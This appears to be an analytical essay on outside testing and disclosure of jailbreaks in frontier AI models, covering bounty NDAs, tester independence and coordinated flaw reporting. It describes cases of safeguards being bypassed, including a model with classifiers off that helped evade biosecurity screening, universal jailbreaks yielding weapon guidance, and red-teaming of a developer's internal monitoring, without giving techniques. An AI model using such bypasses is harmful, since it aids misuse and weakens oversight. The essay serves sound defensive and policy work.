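There is a strong case for giving outside testers more access than customers have. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a good recent example involving misuse. On 26 October, SecureBio's team received several versions of OpenAI's model, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused a set of requests about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions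 with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so a tester with only a customer's access would have missed the problem.

SecureBio then published its own account on 2 December, about two weeks after the release. Although OpenAI had given SecureBio access, the report describes the weakness plainly. But the finding was easy to publish because OpenAI had already fixed the problem. Publishing a serious flaw that the developer hasn't fixed and doesn't want to delay a launch for would be a harder test of a tester's independence.

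Apollo Research argues more broadly for working inside a developer, because many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and nobody can test a procedure by sending prompts to a finished product. The argument concerns misaligned models, but it also applies to misuse, where safeguards depend partly on whether, and how soon, someone at the company reads the classifiers' alerts. An embedded reviewer can also attack the developer's internal systems. One METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

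Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. On independence, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

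The social ties are a real problem, although METR's critical findings are some evidence of its independence. A reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with a company has no obvious motive to invent faults, so a reader can give METR's criticisms nearly full weight and discount its reassurances somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much.

Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a regulator can order a bank to change, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. METR can publish its criticisms, and if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could publish that too. Publication would embarrass Anthropic, which is a weaker sanction than an order but not a trivial one for a company that advertises its caution.

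An invented example shows when access is worth the dependence that comes with it. Suppose an outsider with a customer's access finds half of the serious flaws in a system and reports all of them. An embedded reviewer finds 80% but, hoping to be kept on, leaves out a share of them. The embedded reviewer still reports more flaws than the outsider if that share is below three-eighths (0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5). Most honest professionals would stay well below that. But a reviewer under pressure would be most tempted to leave out the flaw that could stop a launch, and that omission might matter more than everything they reported.

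A developer can therefore get more from using both kinds of tester than from using only one. The embedded reviewer can look for flaws that only an insider would see, and outsiders who have nothing to lose by reporting problems can attack the finished product. If the outsiders keep finding serious problems that aren't in the reviewer's reports, the reviewer is either missing them or leaving them out.

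Some changes would also directly reduce reviewers' dependence on the developer. OpenAI's protocols already include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods. A fixed term that the developer can't cut short would protect a reviewer during an awkward investigation. The biggest change would be for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the reviewers, perhaps from a fund that all developers pay into. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and until there is one, the company under review will usually choose its own reviewers.

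## What testers may publish

Outside testers can tell the public about a broken safeguard only if their contract lets them. Many contracts don't, so most readers learn about tests from the developer, which has a reason to talk about the ones that went well. Some secrecy is necessary, because a description of a working jailbreak can do harm. People disagree about how much a developer should keep secret, and for how long.

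### Why testers can't publish everything

Until the developer fixes a jailbreak, it works for anyone who has it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers keep too much secret, but they also cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. If a researcher posted a universal jailbreak on Monday and the developer blocked it on Friday, such a group would have about four days to use it.

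Some jailbreaks take much longer to fix. Anthropic's severity scale lets graders raise the level of a jailbreak that exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Publishing such a technique could leave the model exposed for months.

Harmful outputs can also remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them, because a correct answer about biological weapons is still just as useful to an attacker. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that possessing or submitting proof that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may be a crime.

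These are good reasons to keep outputs secret permanently and techniques secret at least until there is a fix, but much weaker reasons to hide that a test succeeded. If a developer announced that it had repaired its biology classifiers after a team broke them in 30 hours, an attacker would learn almost nothing useful. The news might encourage a few people to try, but they can already read that UK AISI broke every system it tested up to the end of 2025.

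### What the contracts allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their biology bounties to sign an NDA, but Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme doesn't require one. The table draws on Anthropic's biology terms, OpenAI's announcement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of all three programmes.

| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
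| What the NDA covers | Nearly everything except the programme's existence and the participant's own involvement | All prompts, answers, findings and communications | No NDA |
| Publishing a jailbreak after a fix | Only with consent | Only with consent | Allowed, once the timing is agreed |
| Telling another affected developer | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |

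The terms of Anthropic's biology bounty let the company indefinitely publish anything participants submit. Anthropic could therefore announce that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, and a participant who thought the company had wrongly rejected theirs could not publicly disagree.

Anthropic publishes some of its failures, including the universal jailbreaks that outsiders found in its February 2025 demo and in two later systems. But in a programme with an NDA, the public hears about a failure only if the developer discloses it.

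Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because it faced more outside pressure there, after the government's order against Fable 5, and not because biology is riskier. The timing supports them. A more charitable explanation is that defenders can patch a software flaw once they know about it, but have no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen. That would justify stricter secrecy about biological answers, and perhaps about techniques. It doesn't explain why a participant can't say they found a jailbreak last year that Anthropic has since fixed.

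The cyber programme may also have a weakness. If researchers must agree the timing with Anthropic, a slow reply could delay publication indefinitely. In its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to disclose anything until they have its written confirmation. Setting a deadline would make the right to publish much more valuable.

### How secrecy distorts the record

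Suppose developers run 100 tests, and half of them turn up a universal jailbreak. If the developers publish 80% of the null results and 20% of the jailbreaks, the public sees 40 null results and 10 jailbreaks. Even if every published result is accurate, safeguards appear to hold in four out of five tests when they held in only half.

In this invented example, 40 of the 50 unpublished tests found a jailbreak, so a reader who knew the developers' habits should suspect that an unreported test went badly. This inference doesn't work well for OpenAI's biology bounties, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from any of them. If a company publishes nothing regardless of the outcome, readers can't learn anything about the outcome from its silence.

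A developer can solve this problem by announcing each test before it starts, along with a date when it will publish the result, whatever it is. OpenAI already does the first part by announcing its bounties before they start.

Secrecy also makes a developer's general statements hard to check. On 12 June, the day of the government's order, Anthropic stated that nobody had disclosed to it even a "concerning non-universal potential jailbreak that led to a harmful result". Only Anthropic and the people who had reported jailbreaks could judge that. Three days earlier, Anthropic's system card had described UK AISI getting answers to single hacking questions, so the statement depends heavily on what counts as "concerning" and "harmful". Readers can notice this only because Anthropic had published UK AISI's partial success.

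Low payouts are also ambiguous. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026), a forum post, notes that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities and recently paid $250 on average. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly. OpenAI could settle which explanation is right by publishing anonymised examples of reports it accepted and rejected.

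### Where a jailbreak report can go

A researcher who finds a jailbreak outside a bounty has to find someone who will accept the report. In a table from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists no bounty for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and one at Meta that covers only privacy and security issues. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI's public safety bounty also excludes them, and at its launch OpenAI (2026) directed people interested in jailbreaks to the private campaigns it runs from time to time.

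Google has explained its exclusion in most detail. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, give three reasons:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are really the same one.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and fixing them all may be impossible.

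The first reason makes sense for a programme that protects users from attackers, but little sense for misuse, where the user is the attacker and the victims are other people. The second and third are reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but Google could still accept reports and pay only for universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous fields, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025 with rewards of up to $20,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google said a bounty wasn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked for reports through feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, including a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a legal form that promised no action. Neither had a place to describe a technique. They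 also dispute Google's claim that jailbreaks need long-term work, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

xAI asks people to send jailbreaks to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper did that in October 2025, with redacted evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard went to the press with a jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok that produced sexual and violent images. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that it still worked for the researchers the weekend before publication, and that SpaceXAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

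Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats, and the company's security policy gives an email address for jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere to send a biology jailbreak safely. They could still be right that reports may not reach the right team, since they had to rely on personal contacts. Researchers can also sell jailbreaks to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for many companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, a tiny fraction of what the developers offer for a universal biology jailbreak.

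### Reasons to ignore a report

Developers may also leave reports unanswered because they fear creating evidence for a negligence suit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned of this fear in 2024. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though the company later retreated from that position.

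OpenAI's testimony is evidence that it worries about lawsuits, but not that any company ignores jailbreak reports for that reason. An email could just as easily go unanswered because the safety team is short-staffed. Ignoring reports also seems legally risky, since the sender keeps a copy and a court may be unsympathetic to a company that ignored a warning.

Researchers also have legal worries. Testing a model for harmful outputs usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and broad terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter people from looking for flaws. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says this policy doesn't necessarily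 cover all AI research.

The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. HackerOne now offers a standard version for AI. Companies that adopt it also promise to support researchers if a third party pursues claims over authorised work. Anthropic's security bounty includes a safe harbour, but Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and the policy excludes jailbreaks, so jailbreakers may be unwise to rely on it.

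### The model from software security

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to copy coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped researchers do this for software. It accepts reports, coordinates fixes among the affected companies, and then publishes an advisory. Publication is traditionally delayed by a few months, and no single company can suppress a finding forever.

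Anthropic accepts this principle when it reports vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software. It aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless it sees a compelling security reason not to. Its biology bounty has no comparable time limit.

Programmers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, correct them and ship the correction, but OpenAI's security bounty rules described model safety problems as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A repair may block only one version of a jailbreak, so researchers and developers can disagree about whether the problem has been fixed. An embargo that ends "after the fix" could then last indefinitely. This is a good reason to end the embargo on a set date instead, and to publish only a general description if the weakness remains.

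Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce. The same prompt can get different answers from the same model, and Brown and Jaycox write that Google's staff can't always tell whether a report is wrong or the problem appears only about once every hundred times. At that rate, someone who tries the prompt 100 times has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing the problem, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When Axios tried the Grok jailbreak, Grok refused repeatedly, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

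A company that hosts its own model can update it for everyone at once, whereas many software users take months to install a patch. Embargoes for hosted models could therefore sometimes be shorter than those for software. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't force a repair on existing copies, so no embargo will make it entirely safe to publish a dangerous technique.

Copying software security practice also wouldn't automatically make AI testing open. Security companies have increasingly attached NDAs to their own bounties, and Moussouris, who helped establish coordinated disclosure, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Google requires reasonable notice before publication but otherwise doesn't try to control what its bounty hunters disclose, a policy Brown and Jaycox summarize as "We buy bugs, not silence".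 However, Google's bounties don't cover jailbreaks.

### Proposals for better reporting

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) called for a disclosure process designed for machine learning. In March 2025, a broader group of 34 authors from AI, security, law and policy published a paper on the subject. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise its three main requests in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers should use a standard report that describes the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers should offer a safe harbour and a proper reporting channel. A new Disclosure Coordination Center should send each report to everyone affected and set the delay before publication.

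The standard report would include how often a prompt produces the bad output, which would help with Google's difficulty. A reviewer who knows that a jailbreak works once in 100 tries won't give up after ten. The centre is proposed because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on others. Employees of HackerOne and Bugcrowd helped write the paper. Both companies run bounty programmes and would probably gain business if developers followed the advice, but that doesn't make the advice wrong.

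The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI took up the same question later in 2025. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces their work, which considered paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes for people who get past safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies broadly welcomed such programmes and recommended a clear scope, an internal review to deal with known weaknesses before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports takes a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* reports that they also warned that developers without mature security processes might mishandle the reports they receive. The agencies left open how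 public the programmes should be.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also report the weakness to governments and to any other developer whose model shares it. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would tell all affected developers at once, pay finders from a shared fund, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

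Both men have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's FAR.AI might get more work from developers if outside testing expanded, though it could also lose early access to their models by criticising the developers. Their proposal on NDAs is still persuasive because it separates the dangerous parts of a finding from the parts that mainly embarrass the developer.

Anthropic has adopted a small part of this. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. This gives officials better information, but the finder still has to trust Anthropic to pass the report on accurately.

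### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three let people report anonymously. These figures don't seem to cover Anthropic's or OpenAI's biology bounties, so they make the rules for publishing jailbreaks look more open than they are. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

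The tool they built in response, FLARE-AI, came out in July 2026. Users first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers them to the authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise they fill in at least six fields, and FLARE-AI produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The tool suggests recipients, and the user decides who gets a copy. By default, the tool stores nothing.

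A report sent to CERT/CC goes through its existing process. Carnegie Mellon University says specialists will review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the first release of its reporting system as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so it was still far from a working clearing house.

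Wider sharing increases the risk of a leak. If each of twelve recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak before it was fixed, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, it would probably be better to send the full technique only to developers whose models are vulnerable, and a short notice to everyone else.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement for its members to share information privately. They want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. This sharing could get a jailbreak fixed at several companies instead of one, but it doesn't help customers or regulators unless someone also publishes the usage totals.

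### What a public statement should contain

Anthropic's account of its public bounty for Fable 5 shows that a developer can be specific without helping attackers. It gave the number of attempts, the approximate hours and the number of jailbreaks, and nobody could rebuild the two narrow ones from that. With the following details, a reader could also judge how much the result is worth:

- How many people attacked the system, and how many hours they spent, with separate totals for specialists and everyone else.
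- What access they had, including any view of the classifiers' decisions, any use of automated tools and any exemption from bans.
- Which versions of the model and safeguards they attacked, on what dates, and how these differed from what customers use.
- Which layers of safeguards were switched on.
- What counted as success, who judged it, and whether the developer fixed the rule before the test. The questions themselves can stay secret.
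- Every jailbreak found, including partial ones and those from outside the formal programme, with its severity and the time it took to find. The developer should also give the number of reports it rejected and its main reasons.
- When the developer repaired each flaw, who tested the repair, and whether they searched for new jailbreaks or only replayed the old one. For a flaw that is still open, the developer can publish the count now and the details later.
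- What kinds of information the developer removed, and whether the testers agree that the remaining account is fair.
- How the developer paid the testers, what their NDA forbids, and whether they have other business with the company.
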